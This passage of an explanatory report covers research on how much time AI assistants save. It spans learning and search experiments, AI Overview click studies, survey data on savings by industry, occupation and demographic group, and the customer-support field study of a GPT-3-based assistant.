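Allu and Kagan cite a 2026 survey in which 58% of US consumers were open to shopping with AI, but only 6% had tried it.

### Learning how to do something

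Someone who wants to grow vegetables needs more than a single answer. Melumad and Yun (2025) compared learning from language models with learning from web search in seven experiments with 10,462 people, reported in *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search*. Hedrih (2026) describes the main experiments in *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search*.

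In the first experiment, 1,104 people imagined that a friend wanted advice on planting a vegetable garden. They researched it with either Google or ChatGPT and then wrote the advice. In the second, 1,979 people typed one query and all received the same information, either as a set of linked websites or as a summary in the style of ChatGPT. In the third, everyone used Google to get advice on a healthier lifestyle, and the comparison was between AI Overviews, the summaries above the search results, and ordinary results.

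People who used AI summaries spent less time on their research, but they reported learning fewer new things and put less thought into their advice. Their advice was also shorter and more alike. This happened even when both groups had the same facts, so missing information cannot be the whole explanation. According to infoDOCKET (2025), 1,501 evaluators who did not know where the advice came from rated the advice based on AI summaries as less helpful, less informative and less trustworthy.

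Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy* explains that these experiments measured depth of learning by what people reported and by the advice they wrote, which human judges and text-analysis software assessed. Participants did not have to grow any vegetables, and they received the same pay regardless of how good their advice was. People with their own gardens might have asked ChatGPT more questions. Someone who only needs to know how deep to plant garlic may lose nothing by reading a summary.

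In *From Search to Dialogue* (2026), 120 people completed learning tasks with both ChatGPT and Google, and were more satisfied with the experience and with their learning when they used ChatGPT. This doesn't contradict Melumad and Yun, since people can be satisfied with a quick explanation that teaches them less. A study by Yang and colleagues, cited in *Can You Tell Me?* (2026), is a stronger counterexample. People who had an assistant alongside ordinary search looked at fewer results but learned more, according to a test straight afterwards.

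In the diary study *Learning by Chatting?* (2026), some ChatGPT users felt less in control and unable to learn the way they preferred. Google users felt that choosing their own sources gave them more control.

### Everyday searches

Search engines often show a single fact, such as a shop's closing time, on the results page, so an assistant can save little time. Many searches now also produce an AI Overview, so for many people the practical question is whether that summary helps.

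Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, tested this during people's normal browsing. In January and February 2026, 1,065 Americans installed a browser extension for two weeks. The researchers randomly assigned some to use ordinary Google and others to use Google with the extension removing the AI Overviews and moving the other results up to fill the gap. Participants generally did not notice the change.

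Google produced an AI Overview for about 42% of searches. On those searches, people clicked on an average of 0.38 ordinary results when they could see the overview and 0.61 when they could not. The overviews cut clicks by 38%, a figure Agarwal and Sen later revised to 39.8%. People made just as many searches with the overviews as without them.

Yet in a survey at the end, people without the summaries found information just as easy to find and rated the results just as highly. AI Overviews saved people about one page visit in every four searches that had a summary (0.23 clicks per search), or about one in every ten searches overall. This may be too small a saving for most people to notice over two weeks, especially as many web pages take only seconds to read. Saving clicks may also not make searching less tiring. *AI Overviews in Academic Search* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which AI Overviews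 did not reduce people's mental workload.

Agarwal and Sen sent a third group to Google's AI Mode, a conversational assistant, for every search. Many people in this group dropped out, and others installed software to get around it. Because those who stayed were probably the ones who liked it most, the researchers treat the group's results as exploratory. But the dropout is consistent with Allu and Kagan's finding that a chatbot works better alongside the usual tools than in place of them.

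### Health worries and the news

The answer to a health question often depends on the person's age, symptoms and medicines, which are easier to explain to an assistant than to put into keywords. Most people in Enock and Margetts's British survey trusted chatbots at least somewhat on health, though few trusted them very much.

It is less clear whether people check health answers more carefully. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) points out that much of the research on checking uses general-knowledge questions or ready-made claims instead of people's questions about their own lives. Someone with chest pain has more reason to check an answer than someone in an experiment about SUVs, but is also less able to judge it.

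News is harder for an assistant because the model's training ended before the events happened, so it has to search the web. *Web Retrieval Flusters LLMs* describes three ways this can fail: the question contains a mistake (such as a wrong name), the assistant finds a document that lacks the necessary facts, or it fails to extract the facts from a document that has them.

In an early experiment described by The Decoder, people fact-checked a news story using either ChatGPT or Google. Those using ChatGPT scored 5.83 on average, and those using Google scored 8.37. ChatGPT did badly when people asked whether a statement was true, but it answered correctly when they asked about the underlying facts. The sample was small, and ChatGPT has changed greatly since.

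Assistants that search the web can also choose poor sources. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2026) tested four assistants on 100 claims about subjects that attract misinformation. Perplexity, which is designed for web search, cited the most credible sources, while GPT-4o more often cited unreliable ones on sensitive topics.

### Is convenience bought with accuracy?

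In the car experiment, people who used the assistant saved time in every round, but when the assistant was wrong, they usually were too. The last round is the clearest evidence that a faster answer can be wrong.

Checking a suspect answer can use up the time an assistant saves. In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026), people looked for information in a video, some with an assistant. The assistant normally saved time. But in a round where it gave some people misleading answers, those with a short video took 1.5% longer than people who had only the video. The researchers suggest that some people became suspicious and spent time verifying the answers. With a long video, people given misleading answers still took 24.1% less time, presumably because watching it through would have taken so long.

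The obvious reply is that the systems have improved. GPT-3.5 had to recall the size of a Toyota from its training, whereas an assistant today can look it up and link to the page. Current models also make far fewer simple mistakes. The first part of this reply would help users most if they followed the links, and several studies have measured how often they do:

- People clicked on a source in an AI Overview on just 1% of their visits to pages with one, according to *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), which counted the first three links in each summary. UCLA Anderson Review describes matching data from the Pew Research Center, which tracked almost 70,000 searches by 900 US adults in March 2025.
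- In Melumad and Yun's experiment with a version of ChatGPT that provided links, only about one in four of some 800 people clicked on any of them, as Science News Explores reports.
- *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) compared several assistants and found the most checking among ChatGPT users. Even they clicked on references only about 12% of the time and hovered over them about 22% of the time. Satisfaction stayed high, including with an assistant whose references were less accurate.
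- The ChatGPT users in *Learning by Chatting?* described checking accuracy only seven times, in 98 diary entries.

These rates are low, but clicks are an imperfect measure of checking. Someone may not click because they recognise that the answer is right, or because they don't much care whether it is. People who click on ordinary search results are also mostly looking for an answer, not verifying one. The car experiment is more worrying because its participants had a definite task and were shown a wrong answer, and still didn't check it.

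Links also don't guarantee that the sources support an answer. Popular Science describes a May 2026 study of tens of thousands of Google queries in which the cited sources did not support 11% of AI Overview results. An unsupported statement may still be true, so 11% is not an error rate, but a reader who trusts a link without opening it would not know which statements were unsupported. *When Should I Trust This?* cites research in which people judging whether a claim was true engaged more with evidence when it was built into the answer, for example behind a dropdown button.

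Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how often the assistant is wrong and what a mistake costs. The car experiment allows a rough calculation. The assistant saved 1.8 minutes per question, and on the question it tended to get wrong, it made a wrong choice 46 percentage points more likely. Suppose that accuracy is the same on all other questions:

| Share of questions that trip the assistant | Extra mistakes per 100 questions | Time saved per extra mistake |
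|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | 9.2 | 20 minutes |
| 1 in 20 | 2.3 | 78 minutes |
| 1 in 100 | 0.46 | 6.5 hours |

As assistants improve, users move down the table and save more time for each extra mistake, even if they never check anything. Someone comparing vacuum cleaners might happily accept one extra mistake to save 78 minutes. But when the question is whether two medicines are safe together, users should not accept an extra mistake even to save 6.5 hours, and would do better to spend a few of the minutes they saved on opening the source or ringing a pharmacist.

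## Which kinds of work report the largest and smallest savings?

Workers in information, professional services and finance report the largest savings from AI, at 3% or more of all hours worked in those industries. Workers in hotels, restaurants and personal services report savings of about 1%. People generally save more time if their job consists mostly of reading, analysing and writing. The main exception is clerical workers, who handle text all day but report saving less than half as much as managers.

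A line of work can save a lot of time because many of its workers use an assistant or because each user saves a lot. Suppose that 60% of analysts use an assistant for a report and save 10% of the time it takes, while 15% of clerks use one for a form and save 40%. Averaged over everyone who does the task, both groups save 6%. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick and colleagues express the same idea as a formula for the whole economy:

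Total gain = sum over all tasks of (ω × a × g)

Here ω is the task's share of all work, a is the share of workers who use AI for it, and g is how much more productive those users become. Researchers know much more about a than about g, so most rankings of tasks show where people use AI rather than where it saves them the most time.

### Savings by industry

The quarterly US survey behind the national figure of about 2% also includes hours saved by industry, counting non-users as zero. The table uses this series, by Bick and colleagues, to show the average for each of 12 of the 20 industries from the second quarter of 2025 through the first quarter of 2026. The last column gives the lowest and highest quarterly figures since late 2024.

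| Industry | Average share of hours saved | Range of single quarters |
|---|---|---|
| Information (publishing, broadcasting, telecoms) | 3.6% | 2.7% to 4.1% |
| Professional, scientific and technical services | 3.3% | 2.0% to 3.9% |
| Finance and insurance | 3.0% | 1.6% to 3.5% |
| Real estate and rental | 2.5% | 1.2% to 2.9% |
| Educational services | 2.3% | 1.3% to 2.8% |
| Wholesale trade | 2.3% | 1.1% to 2.6% |
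| Retail trade | 2.1% | 1.3% to 3.9% |
| Agriculture, forestry and fishing | 1.6% | 0.9% to 2.0% |
| Transportation and warehousing | 1.5% | 1.1% to 2.0% |
| Other services (repairs, laundries, hairdressing) | 1.1% | 0.7% to 1.8% |
| Administrative support and waste services | 1.1% | 0.7% to 3.5% |
| Accommodation and food services | 0.9% | 0.6% to 1.6% |

In a 40-hour week, 3.6% is about an hour and 26 minutes, and 0.9% is about 22 minutes.

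Estimates from a single quarter are too noisy to rank industries. According to Bick and colleagues, savings in retail fell from 3.9% to 1.3% between the end of 2024 and the start of 2025, but shop work can't have changed that much in three months. Savings in administrative support and waste services rose from 1.3% to 3.5% in the spring of 2026. The survey reaches about 3,500 workers a quarter, or an average of 174 per industry. Only about four in ten of them used AI in the past week, so the estimate for a typical industry depends on the answers of about 70 people.

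Poleg, in *Where Generative AI Saves Time, by Industry*, averages data from three quarters for this reason and ranks all 20 industries. Company management is near the top along with the three industries already mentioned, all with time savings of 3% to 4%. Public administration, utilities and mining are near the bottom, at around 1%. Poleg concludes that savings depend on how much of a job already involves handling information, not on how modern the industry is.

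The ranking may reflect how many people use AI more than how much it helps each of them. The average US user saves roughly 5.6% of their hours. If users in every industry saved that much, the information industry would save 3.6% of its total hours if 64% of its workers used AI in a given week, and accommodation and food services would save 0.9% if 16% did. The task-level paper reports differences in use of about this size between occupations, with 79% of software developers using AI for their job, compared with 11% of fast food and counter workers. So a restaurant manager who uses ChatGPT for rotas and supplier emails might save as much time as a user at a publishing company.

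Public administration may rank low in the American series partly because fewer of its workers can use AI, rather than because the work is unsuitable. American workers in the sector save around 1% of their hours, but the UK Department for Work and Pensions estimated that staff with a Copilot licence saved 19 minutes a day. That is about 4% of a 7.5-hour day, more than the average for the US information industry. The British figure comes from a different method, though, and covers only people whose employer gave them an assistant.

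### Savings by occupation

Occupation gives a clearer picture than industry, because a bank employs both analysts and cleaners. According to Bick and colleagues, people in computer and mathematical occupations saved an average of 4.1% of their hours over the year to the second quarter of 2026, compared with 3.4% for managers and 3.0% for people in business and financial occupations.

Office and administrative support workers saved only 1.6%, although much of their work involves text. Bick and colleagues report that their savings rose from 0.7% at the end of 2024 to 2.0% in the second quarter of 2026. The rise was fairly steady, so it is more convincing than the sudden jump in administrative services. If it continues, office workers will soon save as much as the average worker, but still much less than managers.

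### Time saved on ten tasks

For *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026), the research group Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos surveyed 1,106 employed US adults from a probability sample in July 2026. Respondents answered questions about ten common work tasks, including whether they used AI for each task, how much of it AI did, and whether it now took more or less time.

Among people who design systems and software, 57% use AI for that task. The share is 46% for analysing data, 39% for reading work documents and 25% for maintaining records, the lowest of the ten tasks. AI rarely does a whole task, and even for designing software, only 10% said it did most or all of the work.

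People reported saving time on 37% of the tasks where AI did part of the work and on 53% of those where it did most or all. Epoch AI suggests, as one possible explanation, that handing over more of a task makes saving time more likely. But people may also hand over more when they are already trying to save time, or AI may do the most on tasks it is good at.

About one in six AI-assisted tasks takes longer than before, whether AI does a small or a large part. The assistant may have slowed people down, or it may have let them do more of the task or do it better. For example, a shop owner who once glanced at last month's sales might now have an assistant compare three years of sales, which takes longer, but the extra time isn't wasted.

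In the Census Bureau's survey, only 3% of recent users said that AI had made their work take longer. This is compatible with Epoch AI's result because the Census Bureau asked about a whole week, in which time saved on some tasks can offset time lost on others. Epoch AI's respondents also compared each task with how it was before, so a task could take longer for reasons unrelated to AI.

Some of the slower tasks may be ones that people used to give to somebody else. One worker in five said that AI now does most or all of a task that they or their team used to give to a coworker or contractor, most often data analysis (7.1% of all respondents). Someone who used to email a spreadsheet to a colleague and now works through it with an assistant spends more of their own time on it. The colleague no longer spends any time on it, but that saving isn't counted in a survey of how people spend their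 own time.

How often people use an assistant for a task may be a poor guide to how much time it saves. In the UK Department for Business and Trade's Copilot diaries, described earlier, emails were the most common writing task but had one of the smallest savings.

### Which tasks people use AI for

Epoch AI's ten tasks leave out most manual and face-to-face work. Bick and colleagues cover far more by tailoring the questions to each person's occupation. Respondents type in their job title, and the survey software matches it to an occupation. They then see the ten most important tasks for that occupation from O*NET, a US government-sponsored database of about 2,000 work activities. Respondents pick the tasks they do (4.7 on average), and AI users mark which of these tasks AI regularly helps them with. The results combine answers from nearly 14,000 workers in four survey rounds between August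 2025 and May 2026.

Reading documents to gather technical information had the highest rate of AI use, at 61.3% of the people who do it. Rates were nearly as high for preparing research reports (60.7%), designing computer systems (59.5%), analysing data to find trends (57.5%) and developing marketing plans (55.0%). Nobody reported using AI to drive trucks, collect specimens from patients or present menus to customers.

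The zeros are uncertain because a task needs only 20 answers to be included in the ranking. If 10% of people used AI for a task, a sample of 20 would include no users about 12% of the time. The broad pattern is more reliable, with correlations between rounds of 0.73 to 0.76 for task rates and 0.80 to 0.84 for occupation rates.

Bick and colleagues call AI use "widespread but shallow". More than 40% of tasks have rates of use above 20%, but fewer than 3% have rates above 50%, and none has a rate above 70%. Several occupations have rates above 80%, which is possible because people in the same job use AI for different tasks. One programmer may use it to write code and another only to read documentation.

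### Why predictions of use are often wrong

Long before such surveys existed, economists tried to predict which jobs AI would affect by scoring each job's "exposure". For one widely used score, Eloundou and others judged in 2024 whether a language model as capable as GPT-4 could at least double a worker's productivity on each task. Bick and colleagues compared three versions of this score with actual AI use. The version that assumes the most capable AI tools explains 50% of the variation in use between occupations and 44% between tasks. The version that assumes the least capable tools explains about 5% and 7%, respectively.

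The table compares actual use in some of the occupations that fit worst with what you would expect from their exposure scores.

| Occupation | Use AI for their job | Expected from exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Receptionists and information clerks | 7.6% | 54.0% |
| Medical secretaries | 16.8% | 61.0% |
| Bank tellers | 18.1% | 51.8% |
| Customer service representatives | 30.1% | 61.0% |
| Laundry and dry-cleaning workers | 49.0% | 20.6% |
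| Construction equipment operators | 60.7% | 19.5% |
| Special education teachers | 70.9% | 38.6% |
| Chief executives | 79.7% | 52.4% |

Some of these gaps are probably partly due to chance. Occupations needed only 20 respondents to qualify, and a list of the worst fits tends to include flukes. But even if only 20 construction equipment operators answered, the margin of error would be about 21 percentage points either way, much less than the 41-point gap. Chance also can't explain why so many clerical jobs fall on the same side.

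Bick and colleagues explain the gaps with a simple model. A worker uses AI for a task if the gain in productivity is greater than the cost of using it, and that cost has three parts:

g > μ + ξ + ε

The first part, μ, covers obstacles that are the same for everyone who does the task, such as a ban on putting patients' records into a chatbot. The second, ξ, depends on the person, including their computer skills and willingness to experiment. The third, ε, reflects why a particular person finds AI easier to use for one task than for another. Exposure scores try to predict g but leave out μ, ξ and ε. According to Bick and colleagues, privacy rules and the consequences of errors limit use in the jobs where it is lower than predicted, while workers with more freedom in how they do their job often find uses that the scores did not predict.

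### Why chat logs give a different ranking

The ranking of tasks in providers' conversation logs barely resembles the survey's. Editing written material accounts for 15.1% of the use that OpenAI recorded, but 0.1% in the survey by Bick and colleagues. The largest task in Anthropic's logs is designing computer systems (16.7%), and in Microsoft's it is gathering information (23.2%). Across 332 types of task, the correlations between the survey and the logs are 0.11 for OpenAI, 0.34 for Anthropic and 0.10 for Microsoft. The correlations between the companies' logs are also low, from 0.08 to 0.38.

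Much of the disagreement comes from O*NET, which describes many tasks by their purpose. If an economics professor asks an assistant to analyse data for a study, O*NET would classify that as researching a topic in their area of expertise. A program that sorts conversations without knowing the person's job will probably classify it as analysing data. Similarly, O*NET lists editing as a task only for occupations that employ 2.4% of workers, but many more people edit as part of writing reports or legal documents. The survey's 0.1% therefore greatly understates how much people edit with AI. OpenAI's 15.1% is a better measure of that, but it doesn't show whose work the editing was part of.

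OpenAI counts messages, so its data also give more weight to tasks that need long conversations. Someone who gets a good summary on the first attempt may save more time than someone who spends half an hour working on a spreadsheet formula with an assistant, but the formula will account for more messages.

### How experience spreads between tasks

Using AI for one task seems to make people more likely to use it for others. Among current users who do the same number of tasks in the same occupation, those who were already using AI six months earlier use it for 0.43 more tasks. Enthusiasts may have started earlier, so Bick and colleagues also tried to separate the effects of enthusiasm and experience.

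They calculated how often other people use AI for each worker's other tasks. This measures how much a person's duties lead them to use AI, regardless of their opinion of it. When AI use for a worker's other tasks was 10 points higher, use for the task in question was 5.4 to 7.0 points higher. People whose duties led them to use AI at work were also more likely to use it at home.

The method assumes that, within a broad occupational group, enthusiasts do not end up in jobs with more tasks suited to AI. This is debatable, since office managers who like software, for example, may take on more data analysis. When the researchers compared only people in the same detailed occupation, those people's tasks were too similar for the method to work well. But if the effect is real, clerical savings may be low partly because clerks have fewer tasks on which to learn to use an assistant. For example, a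 receptionist who never finds a reason to open one will not discover that it could also draft letters to patients.

### How much of the task is text?

Four properties of a task explain much of the pattern, though each has clear exceptions. The most obvious is how much of the work is reading or writing. Language models produce text, and the industries with the largest savings mostly produce documents, analysis and advice.

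Clerical work does not fit this pattern, perhaps because the savings depend on whether people have to compose or digest text, rather than just handle it. Data entry clerks copy information exactly, so they have nothing to draft. Receptionists mostly talk to people in person, and much of what they type goes into short forms. Managers write more reports and proposals, which have no fixed wording and take much longer.

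Construction equipment operators don't fit either, since 61% use AI in a job that seems to involve little text. But many operators could use AI and still save little time. An operator might ask an assistant to explain a fault code or a safety rule once a week and spend the rest of the week at the controls. Bick and colleagues point out that manual and face-to-face jobs also involve planning, communicating and looking things up.

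### How easily can the user check the result?

An assistant saves more time if the user can quickly tell whether its answer is right. Users can't do this quickly when the task is checking documents for accuracy or compliance. If an assistant reports that a contract has no errors, the person responsible still has to read the contract to know whether the assistant missed any. Only 7.9% of people who do this kind of checking use AI for it, compared with the 27.6% expected from the task's exposure score.

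Legal research does not fit this explanation easily. An invented court ruling can look just like a real one, yet half of the people who research laws and precedents use AI to do it (50.1%, against 27.8% expected). They may find it worthwhile because searching takes much longer than checking. A relevant case may take an hour to find, but once the assistant has named it, looking it up in a legal database takes only a few minutes.

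Another possibility is that people may not check the output. In the experiment on choosing cars described earlier, nobody who received a wrong answer questioned it. If people skip checking, they will report larger savings on tasks that are hard to check, because checking is the slow part of those tasks. Epoch AI found that workers use 66% of AI outputs unchanged or with minor edits, and that the amount of editing isn't consistently related to reported time savings. Light editing could mean that the output was good or that nobody read it closely.

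### How much does the assistant need to know?

Explaining a situation to an assistant takes time, especially when the facts are scattered across emails, databases and people's memories. A customer service representative may need to know what the caller bought, the company's refund policy and what a colleague promised last week. If the assistant can't access that information, the representative has to type it in while the customer waits. This may help explain why only 30% of representatives use AI, compared with the 61% expected from their exposure score. Summarising two reports needs almost no explanation, because the documents contain everything relevant. In the Department for Business and Trade's small timed test, staff with Copilot finished that task in less than a third of the time it took without it.

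Special education teachers seem to contradict this. They adapt lessons to each pupil's needs and handle sensitive records, yet 71% of them use AI, about twice the expected rate. One likely reason is that the teacher already knows the pupil and can describe what is needed in a sentence or two, such as a page on volcanoes for a ten-year-old who reads at the level of a seven-year-old. Teachers can also prepare lessons in advance and reuse the same description all term.

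Despite high use among these teachers, savings in educational services as a whole averaged 2.3% of hours, close to the national average. Teachers spend much of the week in front of a class, and an assistant can do little to shorten a lesson.

How much context users have to type also depends on the software. Connecting an assistant to a company's customer records removes most of that typing, so customer service could move up the ranking even if the work stayed the same.

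### What does a mistake cost?

People have good reason to avoid AI, or to check it so carefully that they save nothing, when an error could hurt someone. Only 4.9% of those who prescribe treatments or medical devices use AI for it, compared with 25.5% expected. For preparing medical documents the figures are 14.6% and 27.8%. (The comparison of reported and measured savings, later on, covers clinicians.)

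Finance is the exception. Bad advice can cost a client their pension, but 80% of personal financial advisers use AI, and finance and insurance is among the industries with the largest savings. An adviser can limit the risk by using AI for background research or the first draft of a letter and making the recommendation themselves. The seriousness of a possible mistake may therefore determine which parts of a job people give to AI more than whether they use it at all.

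That doesn't explain why only 18% of bank tellers use it. Tellers also handle other people's money under strict rules, and much of their work is routine. The difference may be that advisers largely decide how to prepare for a meeting, while tellers follow the bank's procedures on the bank's software. Tellers may not be allowed to use an assistant, even if it could save them 20 minutes a day.

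## Why do people doing similar work report different benefits?

In surveys, highly educated and well-paid workers are the most likely to say that AI saves them time. In most experiments, the people who were worst at the task gain the most. These findings can both be true because the surveys compare people who do different work and use AI to different extents, while participants in the experiments do the same job with the same tool.

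### Who reports saving time

Lazer and colleagues at Northeastern University ran the largest survey on this question. It reached 38,375 US adults, including 20,275 workers, between June and August 2026. They counted the 45% of workers who used AI for their work at least once a month as AI users. Of all workers, 33% were users who said that AI saved them at least an hour a week.

| Workers compared by | Share who save an hour or more a week |
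|---|---|
| Education | 59% with a graduate degree, 20% of high school graduates |
| Household income | 54% at $100,000 or more, 19% under $50,000 |
| Gender | 38% of men, 27% of women |
| Age | 39% at 25 to 44, 28% at 45 to 64, 25% at 18 to 24 |
| Industry | 74% in information and technology, 26% in health care and social assistance, 20% in hospitality or service |

Reported savings also rose steeply with seniority. The respondents came from an opt-in online panel, which probably affects the overall level of savings more than the gaps between groups. Most of the gaps are too large to be a result of how the panel was recruited.

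The hours saved are even more unequal than they look in the table. The 9% of workers who save eight hours or more a week account for over half of the hours saved. Two thirds save less than an hour or nothing, so the average is a poor guide to what a typical worker saves.

These answers also imply a larger national total than the surveys described earlier. If 9% of workers save at least eight hours and another 24% save at least one, the average across all workers is at least:

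0.09 × 8 + 0.24 × 1 = 0.96 hours a week

That is 2.4% of a 40-hour week, and the true average of the answers must be higher, because both groups are counted at their minimum. The quarterly US series, which groups all savings above four hours together, gives 2.2%. But a total that depends on a few very large answers is easy to inflate. If one worker in 50 carelessly answered "20 hours" after saving no time, the average for all workers would rise by 24 minutes.

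### Separating use from benefit

As with industries, a gap between groups can come from differences in how much they use assistants or in how much they benefit from using them. Lazer and colleagues give enough detail to separate the two for education. The last row divides the second row by the first.

| | Graduate degree | High school graduates |
|---|---|---|
| Use AI for work at least once a month | 74% | 30% |
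| Use it and save an hour or more a week | 59% | 20% |
| Share of users who save that much | 80% | 67% |

Most of the gap between high school graduates and people with graduate degrees comes from how many of them use AI. If high school graduates used AI as widely as people with graduate degrees, and two thirds of users still saved time, 49% of high school graduates would save an hour or more instead of 20%. If their use stayed at 30% but four fifths of users saved time, the figure would rise only to 24%. The difference in use explains between three quarters and nine tenths of the gap, depending on which change we make first.

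Even the difference between 80% and 67% may mostly reflect how often people use AI rather than how well they use it. Someone who opens an assistant once a month counts as a user but can hardly save an hour every week. In the Census Bureau's survey, 75% of workplace AI users with at least a bachelor's degree had used it in the past week, compared with 59% of those with a high school education or less.

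But the calculation counts people rather than the hours they save. If most of those who save eight hours or more have degrees, highly educated users save much more time than others, and a comparison based on a one-hour threshold would miss that difference.

Bick, Blandin and Deming found that early adoption of generative AI followed much the same pattern by education and occupation as early adoption of the personal computer. Gallup, the polling company, finds that reports of higher productivity are most common in leadership and knowledge-based roles, where people can readily apply AI to daily tasks. In another Gallup publication, *AI Benefits at Work Unevenly Distributed*, Jones (2026) reports that AI users are more likely than other employees to already have a high-quality job.

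Even within a profession, people report different benefits. Dolan (2026), in *How workers are actually using generative AI on the job*, attributes these differences largely to how willing each worker is to learn the technology. Using AI for one task also seems to lead people to try it on others, so two colleagues who start with slightly different habits could end up using it very differently.

In the Northeastern survey, 51% of users but only 10% of other workers thought that AI was raising productivity in jobs like their own. Some non-users are probably right that AI has little to offer in their job. Others may not have seen what it can do, and some users may be generalising from their own enthusiasm.

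### Men and women

Most of the gender gap is in reported benefit rather than use. Pew Research Center's *The gender gap in AI* (2026) reports on the February survey described earlier, in which men and women were about equally likely to use chatbots. Pew gives the shares who find chatbots helpful as percentages of all adults, so the table also converts them to percentages of chatbot users.

| | Men | Women |
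|---|---|---|
| Use chatbots | 50% | 47% |
| Use them daily | 27% | 20% |
| Say they help their productivity (all adults) | 35% | 25% |
| Say they help their productivity (users only) | 70% | 53% |
| Say they help them be informed (users only) | 60% | 55% |
| Say they help their creativity (users only) | 46% | 40% |

If women used chatbots as widely as men but found them no more helpful than they do now, the ten-point gap in productivity would shrink by less than two points.

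Men's greater enthusiasm for AI does not seem to fully explain why they report more benefit than women. Men are more optimistic, with 29% expecting AI to affect them positively over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of women. But general enthusiasm should raise men's answers on every item, and the gap among users is about 17 points for productivity, only about 5 or 6 for being informed or creative, and almost zero for happiness and relationships.

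Frequency of use may better explain why women report less benefit than men. Daily use is more common among men, and the difference is larger at work, where the Census Bureau found that 30% of male AI users and 17% of female users had used it every day in the past week. Men were also more likely to use it to search for information or technical help (42% of male workers and 31% of female workers). They may more often have jobs that suit an assistant, and more of them feel very confident using one (22% of men and 15% of women, according to Pew Research Center). None of these surveys compares men and women who do the same job and use AI equally often, so they can't show whether women benefit less from the same use or describe the benefit more cautiously.

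### Age and disability

Workers under 25 are less likely to save time than those aged 25 to 44. But *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 41% of employed adults under 30 use chatbots for work, about the same as the 43% of those aged 30 to 49. The two surveys use different age bands, but the jobs young people do seem a likelier explanation than reluctance to use chatbots. Many work in shops and restaurants, and someone who works 15 hours a week has fewer hours to save.

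23% of adults aged 65 and over use chatbots, compared with 66% of those under 30. Older users also have less practice and confidence. About 30% of them use a chatbot daily and 26% feel very or extremely confident using one, compared with about 47% on both measures for users under 30.

Yet older users do not seem to be more disappointed. Gottfried and colleagues found that users of all ages gave similar answers about productivity. Older users were less critical about creativity: about 9% of users aged 65 and over said that chatbots hurt their creativity, compared with 30% of users under 30. But more than three quarters of people aged 65 and over do not use chatbots, so those who do are unusual, and their answers are a poor guide to how useful other older people would find them. Much of what older users want from a chatbot is also unrelated to work. Nearly half have used one for medical advice,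 a slightly higher share than among users under 30.

The averages in these surveys may be especially misleading for people with dyslexia or another disability. Lazer and colleagues compare workers by education, income, age, race and several other characteristics, but not by disability. The dyslexic sales lead mentioned earlier, who answers most emails with AI, shows why disability could matter. If someone takes 20 minutes to write and check an email because spelling is hard, an assistant can save them far more time than it saves a colleague who needs 4 minutes. One person's experience cannot show how common such savings are, and someone who uses a screen reader or has trouble typing would need different help.

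### When everyone in the same job gets the same assistant

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) is the best-known study of differences between workers in the same job. It covered 5,172 customer support agents at a large company that sells business software. Most worked in the Philippines and answered technical questions from small business owners in the United States. A typical text chat lasted about 40 minutes, most of it spent working out what was wrong.

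The assistant ran on GPT-3, a predecessor of the model behind the first ChatGPT. It followed each chat and suggested replies and links to the company's technical documents. Its developers had trained it further on past chats, giving extra weight to those by the best agents. Only the agents saw the suggestions, which they could use, edit or ignore.

The company introduced the assistant gradually, mostly between autumn 2020 and early 2021, so agents on the same team received it at different times. This let the researchers compare how each agent's work changed after they got access with how other agents' changed over the same months. They measured productivity as customer problems an agent solved per hour.

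The comparison shows how misleading it can be to set users against non-users:

- Agents with the assistant solved 2.5 problems an hour and agents who never received it solved 1.7, a difference of 47%.
- The first group was better from the start, though. Its members had already solved 2.0 an hour before they got access.
- Once the researchers adjusted for the month, for lasting differences between agents and for time in the job, the gain was 0.30 problems an hour, or 15%.

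Chats became 3.7 minutes shorter on average, and agents handled more of them at once. The share of problems they solved rose by 1.3 percentage points, which could be due to chance, and customer satisfaction hardly changed. The gains were similar in a small pilot where the company randomly chose which agents got access.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues ranked agents by their speed, success in solving problems and customer satisfaction before they had the assistant. Less skilled and less experienced agents solved 30% more problems an hour with it. The best agents gained little speed, and the quality of their chats fell slightly. New agents also improved faster. After two months in the job, those with the assistant did as well as agents without it who had more than six months' experience. Some people still cite figures from a 2023 draft, in which Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported an average gain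 of 14%, and 34% for novices.

A possible explanation is that the assistant had learned from the best agents' chats, so it gave novices the kind of reply an expert would write but gave experts little that was new. As this would predict, novices' messages became more like experts'. Agents' English also improved, especially among those outside the United States. Some of the improvement seems to have been real learning, because agents were still faster than they had been at first when the software broke down and gave no suggestions. Those who had followed the suggestions most closely kept the largest gains.

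Weaker performers also gained most in several other experiments, including the one on professional writing described earlier. But a reader's notes on the published study, also titled *Generative AI at work* (2025), mention research by Otis and colleagues in which AI raised profits only for the most able business managers and lowered them for the rest. According to the notes, the support agents did not have to write prompts. The assistant offered advice unasked, on a stable set of problems. A business owner has to decide what to ask and which advice to follow, and weaker managers may do both badly. Most people who use a chatbot are in a position closer to the owner's than to the agents'.

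The support chats were also relatively long and complex, as noted in *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service. Agents who mostly answer simple questions, such as when a parcel will arrive, have less to learn from an expert.

### How both results can be true

In the experiments, "less skilled" means less skilled than others in the same job, so a novice support agent may have a university degree and an excellent one may have left school at 16. The surveys instead compare university graduates with high school graduates across the whole economy, and most of those people do different work.

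The company also decided who received the assistant, whereas people in the surveys mostly become users because their work gives them a reason to or because they are curious. Both reasons are more common in well-paid office jobs. The company's rollout also favoured stronger agents initially, judging by the 2.0 problems they solved an hour. A tool can help novices most and still widen the gap between groups if few novices use it.

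Finally, a large gain on each task may not add up to many hours a week. If a new receptionist writes for two hours a week and an assistant cuts that by 40%, the receptionist saves 48 minutes. A consultant who spends 20 hours a week on writing and analysis and saves 10% gains two hours. The receptionist's percentage saving is four times as large, but the Northeastern survey would count only the consultant as saving time.

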